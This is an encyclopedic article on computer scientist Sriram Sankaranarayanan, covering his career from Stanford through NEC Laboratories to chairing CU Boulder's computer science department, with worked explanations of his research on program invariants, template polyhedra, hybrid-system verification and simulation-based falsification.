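# Sriram Sankaranarayanan: career and research from Stanford to the University of Colorado Boulder

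## Career, appointments and awards

Sriram Sankaranarayanan is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who develops mathematical methods for checking that software and the machines it runs behave safely. He joined the faculty in 2009 and has chaired the Department of Computer Science since 1 July 2026. According to his department page, *Sriram Sankaranarayanan*, he applies these methods to artificial pancreas systems for people with type 1 diabetes, robot control algorithms, and interactions between people and autonomous machines. An operations researcher in India has the same name.

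### Formal verification and its basic terms

His field is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model of it allows. The usual alternative is testing, which shows only how a program behaves on the inputs tried. Even a small program can have more possible inputs than anyone could try, so it may pass every test and still fail on an untried input. A proof covers all possible inputs, but only to the extent that the model matches the real machine.

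A household thermostat is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose it reads the room temperature once a minute. It turns the heater off at 21 degrees or above, turns it on at 19 or below, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each minute, the room warms by between 0 and 0.2 degrees if the heater is on, and cools by between 0 and 0.1 degrees if it is off. If the room starts at 20 degrees, how high and how low can the temperature go?

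Following the room minute by minute would take forever, so the proof starts by guessing that the temperature is between 18.9 and 21.2 degrees at every reading. This is true at the start, and if it is true at one reading, it is also true at the next. If the reading was 21 or more, the heater is off and the room can only cool, so it stays below the upper limit, and a drop of 0.1 degrees leaves it well above the lower one. If the reading was 19 or less, the heater is on and the same reasoning works in the other direction. For a reading in between, the heater could be on or off, but the room can get no hotter than 21.2 and no colder than 18.9 within one minute. The guess therefore holds at every reading, so an owner who requires that the room never pass 22 degrees can be sure it won't.

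The statement about 18.9 and 21.2 is an invariant, which means it is true of the program's variables every time the program reaches a given point. It is also an inductive assertion, which means it holds at the start and every step preserves it. The method is useful because every inductive assertion is an invariant, so checking a single step is enough to establish what happens over any number of steps.

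A thermostat, its heater and the room form a cyber-physical system, in which software monitors or controls a physical process. The mathematical model of such a system is usually a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with sudden switches between modes. The room's temperature changes continuously, while the heater switches between on and off. In *Time-Aware Relational Abstractions for Hybrid Systems*, Mover, Cimatti and colleagues (2013) use such models for devices in which a discrete controller interacts with a physical "plant", the process under control. The thermostat is also a sampled data control system because it takes a reading once a minute. Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari describe sampled data control systems as quite common in practice and note that larger systems often run many periodic control tasks, each handling a different aspect of the plant.

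If somebody opens a window in January, the room may lose more than 0.1 degrees a minute. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to that room. Most arguments about how much to trust a verified system are about assumptions like this.

A person can find the two limits in the thermostat example with a little arithmetic, but nobody can do this for a real program with dozens of variables. Much of Sankaranarayanan's research has aimed to make computers find such limits. In *Mathematical Analysis of Programs*, a talk he gave as a doctoral student, he listed properties that an automatic analysis can infer, including bounds on variables, whether a program can reach a given set of states, and whether it is free of deadlock, where parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely.

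### Education and early career

Sankaranarayanan grew up in Calcutta and studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, graduating in 2000 with a Bachelor of Technology degree. He then went to Stanford University, where he received a master's degree in 2002 and, according to Siebel Scholars, completed his doctorate in September 2005. His advisers were Zohar Manna, a leading figure in program verification, and Henny Sipma, a researcher in Manna's group. *Sriram Sankaranarayanan, Ph.D*, his entry in the online adviser genealogy Academic Tree, lists only Manna and gives the thesis title as "Mathematical analysis of programs". His thesis work was on computing invariants automatically.

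From 2005 to 2009 he was on the research staff at NEC Laboratories America in Princeton, New Jersey, part of the Japanese electronics company NEC. These dates come from an older CU Boulder page, *Sriram Sankaranarayanan*, which also lists him in two research groups at Boulder, one on programming languages and verification and the other on computer and cyber-physical systems.

### Posts at Boulder

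He arrived at Boulder in 2009 and was an assistant professor in March 2010. University records give only approximate dates for his later promotions. CU Boulder's undated biography, *Sriram Sankaranarayanan*, lists him as an associate professor and includes two awards from 2014, so he held that rank in 2014 or later. He was a full professor by 23 May 2022, when CU Boulder published news of a teaching prize.

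The prize came from Coursera, an online course company, and helps to explain his next post. Sankaranarayanan had built a sequence of online courses called "Data Structures and Algorithms" for the university's master's degree in data science, which students take through Coursera. The courses use Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with code that students can run, and software grades much of the work. Coursera (2022) gave the sequence its Innovation Award, noting more than 10,000 enrolments and an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. It also praised the route into the degree, in which students start with degree-level courses and skip the traditional application. Coursera gave the award to the university and the course, but CU Boulder's *Innovation Award*, the university's own record, credits Sankaranarayanan personally. By the middle of 2026, Coursera counted 103,298 learners across five of his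 courses, a wider set than the 2022 figure covered.

Sankaranarayanan became associate dean for digital education in the College of Engineering and Applied Science on 1 July 2023, according to CU Boulder's *CU Engineering Weekly Digest* (2023). He appears to have succeeded William Kuskin, who held the post in September 2021, according to an organisation chart from CU Boulder (2021). In CU Boulder's *Message from the Dean* (2023), the dean thanked Kuskin as one of three outgoing associate deans.

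He also continued to teach on campus. CU Boulder course listings show him as the main instructor of the undergraduate course on principles of programming languages in eight semesters between autumn 2018 and autumn 2025. He taught graduate courses on algorithms and on linear programming, the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. One of the program analyses from his research at Stanford works by solving many such problems.

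While associate dean, he held the S.J. Archuleta endowed professorship. CU Boulder's *Sriram Sankaranarayanan*, his department page from that period, lists both titles, but the year the professorship began is uncertain. The college normally makes these appointments for four years from 1 July and can renew them based on performance. According to CU Boulder's *Endowed Appointments*, holders receive a stipend of up to 10% of their academic-year salary and a small to moderate amount of discretionary funds. The dean chooses the holders each spring after consulting the department chairs.

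He became department chair on 1 July 2026, exactly three years after his associate deanship began. CU Boulder's *New chair remains focused on opportunities in computer science* describes the year he took over as a challenging one for the field.

### Awards

The honours below come from the biography he used as an associate professor, except the Coursera prize, which is more recent.

| Year | Award | Awarding body |
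|---|---|---|
| 2000 | President's Gold Medal | IIT Kharagpur |
| 2005 | Siebel Scholarship, for the academic year 2004–2005 | Siebel Scholars |
| 2010 (2009 in his biography) | CAREER award | National Science Foundation |
| 2012 | Dean's award for outstanding junior faculty | University of Colorado Boulder |
| 2014 | Outstanding teaching award | University of Colorado Boulder |
| 2014 | Provost's faculty achievement award | University of Colorado Boulder |
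| 2022 | Innovation Award | Coursera |

### The CAREER award

The CAREER award affected his research most directly because it funded five years of it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER) for academics near the start of their careers and expects them to combine research with teaching. CU Boulder's *Six CU-Boulder Professors Win National Science Foundation CAREER Awards* (2010) reports that the grants that year ranged from $400,000 to $530,000 over five years. All six Boulder winners were assistant professors, and Sankaranarayanan had joined most recently, the year before.

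His $459,648 NSF grant ran from 1 March 2010 to 28 February 2015. The aim was to build verification tools that find harmful defects in cyber-physical systems, and NSF's summary mentions cars, aircraft electronics, medical devices and power distribution. The first task was to develop modelling languages that could describe realistic designs without including so much detail that the models were too large to analyse, or leaving out so much that they could hide a defect.

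The project also dealt with numerical precision loss. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round. This happens in both fixed-point arithmetic, where the number of digits after the point never changes, and floating-point arithmetic, where the point can move. In a controller, a rounding error in one cycle can affect the next.

The thermostat shows the harm this can do. Suppose its memory holds temperatures only in steps of 0.4 degrees and rounds down, so it can store 20.8 or 21.2 but nothing in between. A room at 21.1 degrees is stored as 20.8, which is under 21, so the heater keeps running. The same thing happens just below 21.2, and a minute later the room can be at almost 21.4. The program's logic has not changed, but the upper limit of 21.2 holds only if temperatures are stored exactly. A verifier who treats the stored numbers as exact will miss this kind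 of defect.

The last technical part concerned nonlinear systems. In a linear system the rates of change are sums of fixed multiples of the variables, and mathematicians have good general methods for such equations. Many physical processes are different. The air resistance on a car, for instance, grows roughly with the square of its speed. The project set out to handle such systems with three kinds of mathematics:

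- Interval analysis computes with ranges in place of single numbers. If x lies between 1 and 2, then x² lies between 1 and 4. The results are safe but can be loose: computed this way, x − x comes out as anything from −1 to 1, although the true answer is always 0.
- Convex optimization deals with problems shaped like a bowl, in which any point lower than all its neighbours is the lowest point overall. This makes the search for a best or worst case far more reliable.
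- Symbolic decision procedures are algorithms that settle whether a formula can be true by manipulating the formula itself, without trying out numbers.

The project included an undergraduate and graduate curriculum on rigorous software engineering for cyber-physical systems, and the tools were to be open source.

In June 2026 Sankaranarayanan began work as principal investigator on a $600,000 NSF cyber-physical systems (*CPS*) grant that runs until May 2029. The project continues his work on nonlinear systems. It focuses on reachability analysis, which involves working out the reachable set, or all the states a system can get into from its permitted starting states. According to the grant summary, existing methods are difficult to scale to complex nonlinear systems, and components built with artificial intelligence make the problem especially hard.

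The acknowledgements in his papers identify the earlier grant as his. In a 2011 paper on hybrid systems, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari state that NSF Career grant CNS-0953941, the $459,648 award, supported his share of the work. Zutshi and colleagues acknowledge the same grant in their paper on sampled data control systems.

His biography dates his CAREER award to 2009, while CU Boulder's *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)*, an entry in the university's database of faculty honours, gives 2010. The difference probably arises because NSF assigns the grant to fiscal year 2009, which ended that September, but funding began on 1 March 2010 and the university announced the award on 18 March. Both dates are defensible, though 2010 is better for comparing him with the other Boulder winners, whom the university announced as the 2010 group.

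One of those winners was Aaron Bradley, who had also worked with Manna at Stanford and had come to Boulder in 2008, a year before Sankaranarayanan. Bradley, who was in a different department (electrical, computer and energy engineering), won for a new technique in model checking. Model checking is a branch of verification in which a program automatically searches a system's possible states for one that breaks a requirement.

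## Doctoral research at Stanford on finding program invariants

At Stanford, Sankaranarayanan worked on how a computer could calculate limits like the two in the thermostat proof. The usual aim is to prove that a program is safe, meaning it never reaches a bad state, such as reading past the end of an array. For this proof, a verifier needs an inductive assertion strong enough to rule out the bad state.

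Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare introduced proofs of this kind in the late 1960s. Manna helped develop formal methods of proof from his doctoral work onwards, later with the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer science pioneer Zohar Manna dies at age 79* (2018). By the time Sankaranarayanan joined the group, researchers understood well how to check an inductive assertion, but finding one was harder.

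### Abstract interpretation and widening

The dominant method was abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977. It finds invariants by running a program on approximate sets of states instead of single values. The computer starts with the permitted starting states, adds the states that the program can reach in one step, and repeats until no new states appear. The final set contains every reachable state, so its description is an invariant.

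The repetition may never end. If a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each round, the computer finds the range 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, then 0 to 3, and never reaches "0 or more". Abstract interpretation handles this with widening, which drops the limits that keep moving. For the counter, it drops the upper limit and keeps the lower one, which correctly gives "0 or more". But widening is a guess based on how the limits have changed so far, and it can drop limits it should have kept.

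In *Constraint-Based Linear-Relations Analysis* (2004), Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna show standard widening failing on a small program with two variables, x and y, that start at 0. Each step of the program either replaces x with x + 2y and y with 1 − y, or adds 1 to x and 2 to y. The sum x + y can never be negative, because the first kind of step raises it by 1 and the second by 3. Standard widening loses this limit and every other. A newer form of widening found good limits if the computer first did two or three ordinary rounds of analysis, but found nothing after zero, one or four. More computing can therefore give a worse answer, and a user has no obvious way to choose the number of rounds.

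### Farkas' lemma

Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma, in *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving* (2003), avoided both the repetition and the guess. They wrote the invariant as a template, a formula with a fixed form and unknown numbers:

c1·x1 + … + cn·xn + d ≤ 0

Here x1 to xn are the program's variables, and the computer has to solve for c1 to cn and d. The inequality must hold at the start, and if it holds before a step, it must hold after it. The second condition is awkward because it must be met for all values of the variables, and there are infinitely many.

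Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, reduces this to a finite problem. Take a list of m linear inequalities that has at least one solution, and write the k-th as ak1·x1 + … + akn·xn + bk ≤ 0. The list implies the template inequality if and only if there are numbers λ0, λ1, …, λm, none of them negative, such that

- cj = λ1·a1j + … + λm·amj for every j from 1 to n, and
- d = λ1·b1 + … + λm·bm − λ0.

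In other words, every linear consequence of the list comes from multiplying the inequalities by non-negative numbers, adding them, and perhaps loosening the result. For example, x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 4 imply x + 2y ≤ 12. Adding the first to twice the second gives x + 2y ≤ 11, and loosening that by 1 gives 12. If the list contains an equation, its multiplier can also be negative.

The "if" half of the lemma guarantees that every solution is a true invariant, and the "only if" half that the method misses no inequality that is inductive by itself. A step that can never happen needs separate treatment, because its list of inequalities has no solution.

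Before the 2003 paper on invariants, two of its three authors, Colón and Sipma, had used similar geometry to prove that loops stop. Their *Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (2001) describes how to search for a ranking function, a quantity that falls in every round of a loop but cannot fall forever. It represents both the inequalities and the candidate functions as polyhedral cones, which are regions bounded by flat faces through the origin.

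### A worked example

The paper's main example has two variables, i and j, which start at 2 and 0. Each round either adds 4 to i, or adds 2 to i and 1 to j. The template is c1·i + c2·j + d ≤ 0.

Putting in the starting values gives the first condition, 2c1 + d ≤ 0.

The first kind of round replaces i with i + 4, so the left side of the template becomes c1·i + c2·j + d + 4c1. By Farkas' lemma, this must equal µ·(c1·i + c2·j + d) − λ0 for some nonnegative µ and λ0. Matching the coefficients of i and j gives c1 = µ·c1 and c2 = µ·c2, so either µ is 1, or c1 and c2 are both 0 and the inequality doesn't involve i or j. If µ = 1, the remaining terms give 4c1 = −λ0, so c1 ≤ 0.

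The second kind of round adds 2c1 + c2 to the left side. The same reasoning gives 2c1 + c2 ≤ 0.

Three conditions therefore describe all the useful solutions: 2c1 + d ≤ 0, c1 ≤ 0 and 2c1 + c2 ≤ 0. Every solution is a sum of non-negative multiples of three basic ones:

| c1 | c2 | d | Resulting inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 ≤ 0, which is always true |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | j ≥ 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | i ≥ 2j + 2 |

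Both of the informative results are easy to check by hand. The variable j starts at 0 and never goes down, so j ≥ 0. At the start, i and 2j + 2 both equal 2. The first kind of round raises i by 4 and leaves 2j + 2 unchanged, while the second raises both by 2, so i ≥ 2j + 2 always holds. Together the two inequalities imply i ≥ 2.

Widening does equally well on this program. In his 2006 slides, *Constraint-Based Static Analysis of Programs*, Manna solves it both ways and gets the same invariants. A better test is a program that the 2003 paper calls "increment". It starts with i = 1, j = 1 and k between 0 and 1. Each round adds 1 to i, adds k to j and subtracts 1 from k. Since i starts at 1 and only goes up, i ≥ 1 always holds, but the polyhedral analysis that Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs published in 1978 misses this invariant. The template method finds it at the first attempt. Colón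 and colleagues attribute the difference to j and k, which have no effect on i but weaken what the older analysis can infer about it. They report the same problem in a more realistic merge sort program.

They also applied the method to a robot that alternates between moving roughly north-east and roughly south-east, for one to two seconds at a time. They asked whether it could ever reach the point 9 units east and 12 units north of its start. The robot moves east by at least one unit a second, so it is 9 units east after at most 9 seconds. The invariants also show that its distance north is never more than the elapsed seconds plus 2, so it is at most 11 units north by then and cannot reach the point.

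### The cost of exact solutions

The method's weakness is that µ and c1 are both unknown, so their product makes the constraints nonlinear even though the program and the invariant are linear. In the worked example the product splits into two easy cases, but in a larger program each path around a loop adds its own multiplier, and the number of cases grows. General algorithms for these constraints take exponential time, and Colón and colleagues state that existing techniques could solve them only for small or medium-sized problems. Even the three-variable robot produced a formula too large to simplify, so they looked for invariants with at most two variables at a time.

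The method is also less complete in practice than in theory. The theory covers several inequalities that support one another, but the constraints for finding more than one at a time were too complex to solve exactly except on the smallest systems. Sankaranarayanan and his co-authors therefore searched for one inequality at a time, and could repeat the search with earlier results added as known facts.

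A year later, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported that exact solving was limited to five variables. They handled more by factoring the constraints into cases, as in the worked example, and by setting multipliers that were hard to solve for to 0 or 1. This can miss invariants, but any it finds are still correct. Their method was usually slower than widening on small programs. A three-variable train model, for example, took 0.86 seconds instead of 0.02. It did better on large programs, such as an 18-variable model of a convoy of four cars, which it finished in about 17 minutes, while two forms of widening were still running after an hour.

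None of the three methods finished within an hour on a scheduler with five processes and 16 variables. The template method had found 19 useful cases after 700 seconds, and the 75,791 cases it produced in the remaining 2,900 seconds added nothing. The researchers could stop it early and keep the invariants it had found, which is a practical advantage over abstract interpretation, where an intermediate set may not yet contain every reachable state.

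### Polynomial equations

Linear inequalities cannot describe a program that multiplies two variables. One such program computes i times j0 by repeated addition. It starts with s = 0 and j = j0, and each round adds i to s and subtracts 1 from j. When j reaches 0, s should equal i·j0. The invariant that proves this is s = i·(j0 − j), which contains products of variables.

Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna (2004), in *Non-linear Loop Invariant Generation using Gröbner Bases*, extended templates to polynomial equations like this one. Instead of Farkas' lemma, they used the algebraic fact that if several polynomials all equal zero, multiplying each by any polynomial and adding the results also gives zero. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums an ideal.

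A computer can test whether a polynomial belongs to an ideal by dividing it repeatedly by the polynomials that generate the ideal and checking whether the remainder is zero. However, the remainder may depend on the order of the divisions. A Gröbner basis is another set of polynomials that generates the same ideal and leaves the same remainder in any order. When the polynomial being divided is a template, the remainder contains the template's unknown coefficients, and setting the coefficient of each term in the remainder to zero gives equations for those unknowns.

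The paper applies this to the multiplication program with a template of 15 terms. Three of the terms are enough to show how it works: c1·s + c2·i·j + c3·i·j0 = 0. At the start, s = 0 and j = j0, so (c2 + c3)·i·j0 must be zero for all values of i and j0, which means c3 = −c2. Each round changes the left side by (c1 − c2)·i, so c1 must equal c2 for the left side to stay at zero. Dividing by c1 gives the invariant s + i·j − i·j0 = 0.

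Requiring every step to preserve the equation caused the same difficulty as before, because the unknown template is also one of the assumptions. An exact encoding exists, but Sankaranarayanan and his co-authors called it impractical even for simple programs. They usually imposed a stricter condition, that the polynomial's value after a step must be a constant multiple of its value before. If the value was zero, it stays zero, so every solution is still an invariant. The resulting constraints are much easier to solve, and factoring them into cases was nearly always enough.

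The stricter test misses some invariants. For example, suppose x starts at 0 and each round squares it. Then x = 0 is an invariant, but the test rejects it because x² is not a constant multiple of x. The user also has to choose the highest power in the template beforehand. The method does not handle inequalities, and it treats a loop condition such as "while y1 > y2" as a free choice between continuing and stopping.

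The paper's other examples show what equations alone can and cannot prove. In a program where readers and writers share data, the method found that the number of readers times the number of writers is always zero, so the two groups never have access at the same time. For a division routine of the kind built into hardware, it proved that the original number equals the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder. The method could not supply the limit on the remainder's size that a full proof of division also needs, because that limit is an inequality.

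### Template polyhedra

The next paper, *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming* (2005), by Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna, kept to linear inequalities and fixed their left-hand sides in advance. This made the problem easier because the computer had to find only the constants. For the program in the worked example, a user might choose j and i − 2j and ask how low and how high each can go. The answers bound a region with flat faces whose directions never change, now called a template polyhedron.

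With the left-hand sides fixed, the products of unknowns disappear. The method returns to abstract interpretation and follows the program forward in rounds, each time computing how far each left-hand side can move given the current limits. Each of these computations is a linear program, and fast, reliable software for solving linear programs already existed. The number of linear programs grows at most with the square of the number of left-hand sides, multiplied by the number of places and steps in the program. General polyhedral analysis, by contrast, can take exponential time.

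In the worked example, the lower limit of i − 2j stays at 2 while the upper limit goes from 2 to 6, 10 and 14. Some form of widening is still necessary, so the method drops any limit that has changed too often. The experiments allowed three changes. The lower limit remains and gives i ≥ 2j + 2.

A poor choice of left-hand sides loses information that the 2003 method would find. A user who supplied only i and j would learn that i ≥ 2 and j ≥ 0, but not that i ≥ 2j + 2. Sankaranarayanan and his coauthors took candidates from the program's starting conditions, its tests, and the property they wanted to prove. They also added what they called support expressions. In the program with x and y from the 2004 paper, proving that x is never negative also requires x + 2y ≥ 0, because one kind of round replaces x with x + 2y. The method finds the expression x + 2y by substituting the update into x. The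 two inequalities are inductive together but not separately, so a search for single inequalities cannot find them.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on 20 programs with 3 to 52 variables. The programs included models of network protocols, simplified Java programs and standard academic examples.

| Program | Variables | Linear programs solved | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| heapsort | 5 | 1,751 | 0.34 |
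| csm | 13 | 14,890 | 9.65 |
| mesh2x2 | 32 | 52,622 | 43.9 |
| incdec | 32 | 103,841 | 287.54 |
| bigjava | 44 | 122,643 | 331.98 |
| mesh3x2 | 52 | 216,600 | 432.85 |

The largest program, which had far more than the five variables that exact solving could handle, took just over seven minutes and 67 megabytes of memory. The method was no faster than its predecessor on small programs. A seven-variable model of cars took 3.72 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for the previous year's template method. Sankaranarayanan and his coauthors describe the invariants as mixed in quality. They were strong enough to prove the required property for most of the programs, including csm and bigjava, but not for incdec or the 18-variable consprod.

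The software solved the linear programs in floating-point arithmetic, so the authors rounded carefully and then checked the finished invariants in exact arithmetic.

### The dissertation and the Stanford group

In a talk with the same title as his dissertation, Sankaranarayanan brought together two lines of his work on numerical programs, which calculate with integers and real numbers. He presented the scalable analysis based on linear programming for linear programs, and the analysis based on Gröbner bases, which he had by then extended to hybrid systems, for nonlinear ones. He also counted models of control systems and biochemical reactions as numerical programs, so the same mathematics could apply beyond ordinary software.

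Colón was first author of the 2003 paper, which built on his earlier work with Sipma on termination. Sipma co-wrote that paper and the three that followed. Manna, who supervised the wider programme, co-wrote the last three. He trained 30 doctoral students in all, according to Stanford News. Bradley did not co-write any of the four papers, but the 2005 paper thanks him and Colón for comments, and Manna lists him among the collaborators on constraint-based analysis.

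Nonlinear inequalities remained largely out of reach, and Manna listed them in 2006 as still under investigation. The 2005 paper had suggested approaching them with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization for which the mathematician Pablo Parrilo had worked out a nonlinear counterpart of Farkas' lemma.

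## NEC Laboratories and the move from software to physical systems

At NEC Laboratories, Sankaranarayanan worked mainly with Franjo Ivančić and Aarti Gupta. Ivančić's publication list includes 13 papers he co-wrote with Sankaranarayanan between 2006 and 2009. The three from 2006 and 2007 are about software. Two from 2008 are about hybrid systems, and two from 2009 are about models built in Simulink, a program that engineers use to design and simulate controllers. Sankaranarayanan had already extended his invariant methods to hybrid systems at Stanford, and Ivančić had written his 2003 dissertation on hybrid systems at the University of Pennsylvania.

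### Checking C programs with F-Soft

The software papers centred on F-Soft, NEC's analyser for C programs. *F-Soft* (2005), by Ivančić, Yang and colleagues, describes an early version that translates a program into a model with only true-or-false variables and then searches the model for errors. Sankaranarayanan was not a co-author of that paper. His papers with the group mostly improved the part of the tool that uses abstract interpretation.

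One common error in C is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of an array. If the array has n elements, numbered from 0, and the program writes to position i, then i must be at most n − 1. Simple analysers compute only numerical limits, such as "i is between 0 and 99", which are little help if n is unknown until the program runs. *Program analysis using symbolic ranges* (Sankaranarayanan, Ivančić and Gupta, 2007) describes an analyser whose limits can contain other variables, so it can find that i ≤ n − 1.

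Branches cause another difficulty. Suppose a program sets a length to −1 whenever a pointer is empty, and later uses the length only if the pointer is not empty. An ordinary analyser merges its results where the two branches meet. It then records that the pointer may be empty and that the length may be −1, but not that these occur together, so it warns about an error that cannot happen.

Analysing each path separately avoids the false warning, but a moderately sized program can have millions of paths. *Program Analysis via Satisfiability Modulo Path Programs* (2010), by Harris, Sankaranarayanan, Ivančić and Gupta, presents a way to skip most of them. The method proves one path safe and works out which steps the proof depends on. Any other path that contains those steps, and nothing that interferes with them, is safe for the same reason. A test program based on the mail server sendmail had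 more than 1.2 million paths, and the method examined 204 of them.

They compared it with BLAST, a well-known analyser, on ten sendmail programs containing 551 checks. Their method took about an hour in total and proved 250 of the checks, while BLAST took about 42 hours and proved 390.

They also ran F-Soft on three larger open-source programs: the web server thttpd, the OpenSSH remote-login server, and the video compression library xvidcore.

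| Program | Lines of code | Checks | Proved by ordinary analysis | Proved path by path | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thttpd | 14,700 | 12,161 | 11,069 | 512 | 580 |
| OpenSSH server | 30,100 | 42,773 | 41,182 | 564 | 1,027 |
| xvidcore | 63,900 | 17,219 | 12,020 | 2,090 | 3,109 |

F-Soft proved about 93% of the checks overall. Harris and Sankaranarayanan call the unproved checks potential violations and do not report how many were real defects in these three programs. F-Soft analysed one function at a time, relying on assumptions about each function's inputs that a companion tool had guessed. If an assumption is wrong, the proof may not apply.

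In *DC2* (2011), Sankaranarayanan and his NEC colleagues addressed the problem of giving programmers too many warnings to read, a number that could exceed 4,700. They attributed "a profusion of false alarms" to approximate models. When a user marks a warning as false, DC2 automatically adjusts its assumptions about the functions involved. The group later described this approach as part of VARVEL, NEC's checker for C, in *Scalable and scope-bounded software verification in Varvel* (2014), by Ivančić, Balakrishnan and colleagues. According to NEC, VARVEL came out of its laboratories' attempt to apply a model checker for chip designs to source code.

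### Template polyhedra for hybrid systems

A program's variables change only when the program takes a step, but a hybrid system's variables also change between steps, so an analyser has to account for every moment. In *Symbolic Model Checking of Hybrid Systems Using Template Polyhedra* (2008), Sankaranarayanan, Ivančić and Thao Dang, a researcher at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, did this with the template polyhedra from Sankaranarayanan's Stanford work.

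Their method divides time into short slices. For each slice, it computes a template polyhedron that contains every state the system could be in during that slice. Together, these polyhedra form a flowpipe that encloses the reachable set.

The paper's example is a circuit that charges a capacitor towards 5 volts, then switches and discharges it. While the capacitor charges, its voltage v rises at a rate of (5 − v)/2. Suppose v starts between 0 and 0.1, and the first slice lasts 0.1 seconds. How high can v get? A Taylor series expresses the voltage at time t through its rates of change at the start:

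v(t) = v(0) + v′(0)·t + v″(0)·t²/2 + … + remainder

The method finds the largest possible value of each term separately:

- The starting voltage v(0) is at most 0.1.
- The rate v′(0) is (5 − v(0))/2, which is largest when v(0) is 0, so it is at most 2.5.
- The second derivative v″(0) is (v(0) − 5)/4, which is at most −1.225. Half of this is −0.6125.

So v(t) is at most 0.1 + 2.5t − 0.6125t² plus some much smaller terms. At the end of the slice, this bound is about 0.344 volts, while the true maximum is about 0.339. The bound is too high because it uses a starting voltage of 0.1 in one term and 0 in the next, and no single run can have both.

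The remainder depends on the voltage at some unknown moment during the slice. The method therefore uses the worst case over the whole range the mode allows, here 0 to 5 volts. After six terms the remainder is so small that this makes almost no difference.

The same series is used to move the shape forward for later slices. If the voltage is v now, it will be about 0.9512v + 0.2439 after 0.1 seconds, so putting in 0.344 gives an upper limit of 0.571 for the second slice. The calculation stops when the shape leaves the range the mode allows or falls entirely inside an earlier one, because later slices can't add anything new.

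With more variables, finding the largest value of each term is a linear program, and so is computing the new shape when the system switches modes, which makes the method fast. The method also works when the rates of change are nonlinear, but it then has to solve other kinds of optimization problems, and the researchers built their tool only for linear systems. Long slices are quick to compute but give looser shapes, so the user has to find a suitable slice length by trial and error.

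The researchers tested their tool, TimePass, on 13 standard problems with two to five variables. The basic version proved nine of them safe, and adding a calculation that first narrowed each mode's range raised the total to 12. The extra step also cut the time for one navigation problem from 1,147 seconds to 18. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say theirs was the first known verification of four of the hardest problems, nav05 to nav08, but their own results list nav06 as unproved.

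The researchers had no suitable large models from industry, so they generated artificial ones to see how the method scaled. It found proofs for all 30 systems with 10 to 40 variables and for five of the six with 80 variables, but timed out after an hour on the sixth. All these experiments used floating-point arithmetic. The researchers describe how to check the answers exactly, but the published results do not include that check.

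### Searching simulations for failures

Many industrial models were too complicated for this kind of proof. In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2011), Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues give the example of a car's automatic transmission. Only two quantities in the model change continuously, the speeds of the car and the engine, but it also contains lookup tables and switching rules that the best verification tools of the time could not handle.

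An engineer can still simulate the transmission, but choosing which runs to simulate is hard because the driver can move the throttle in endless ways during 30 seconds. Falsification searches simulations for a run that breaks a requirement. In *Monte Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties* (2010), Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan, Georgios Fainekos, Ivančić, Gupta and George Pappas guided this search with a score called robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking the requirement. The paper appeared after Sankaranarayanan had left for Boulder, but the idea dates from his time at NEC, which applied for a patent on it. The application, *System and Method for Feedback-Guided Test Generation* (2010), lists Gupta, Ivančić, Sankaranarayanan and Nghiem among its inventors.

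Suppose a car must never go faster than 120 km/h. A run with a top speed of 112 has a robustness of 8, and a run with a top speed of 123 has a robustness of −3, which means it breaks the requirement. A pass-or-fail test would treat top speeds of 60 and 119 the same, although the second is much closer to a failure. If a run has a robustness of 8, any other run that stays within 8 km/h of it at every moment must also obey the limit.

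The search then works as follows:

1. Describe the input with a few numbers, such as the throttle position at several moments, and choose their values at random.
2. Simulate the system and compute the robustness of the run.
3. If the robustness is negative, report the run as a failure.
4. Otherwise, change the input at random and simulate again. If the new robustness is lower, continue from the new input. If it is higher, usually go back to the old one.
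5. Repeat until a run fails or time runs out.

The word "usually" in step 4 matters because a search that accepted only improvements could get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but still far from a failure. Under a standard rule, the search accepts an increase of d in robustness with probability e^(−βd), where β is a positive number chosen in advance. With β = 0.5, moving from a top speed of 112 to one of 108 raises the robustness by 4, so the search would accept it about 14% of the time. In the long run, this random walk tries low-robustness inputs more often than high-robustness ones.

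Uniform sampling, the obvious alternative, picks every input with equal probability and ignores earlier results. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments on complex systems, the guided search found violations of requirements more consistently than uniform sampling. This advantage depends on robustness dropping at inputs near a defect, because those drops guide the random walk toward it.

The method can also handle requirements that involve timing. Engineers write these in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "if the temperature stays above 10 degrees for a minute, it must fall below 10 within the next two". The requirement for the transmission was that either the car stays under 120 km/h or the engine stays under 4,500 revolutions per minute. A run violates this requirement only if it exceeds both limits, and Abbas and colleagues show a throttle pattern that causes this.

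In 2011 Sankaranarayanan and three researchers at Arizona State University released a tool for this kind of search that runs in Matlab, Simulink's parent program. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues) demonstrates the tool on a heating system that moves four heaters between ten rooms. The heaters can be placed in 210 ways and switched on and off in 16 combinations, which makes 3,360 modes. Every room started at between 17 and 18 degrees and was not supposed to fall below its own limit, which was between 13 and 14.5 degrees. The tool found a run with a robustness of −0.429, and the negative value means that at least one room fell below its limit.

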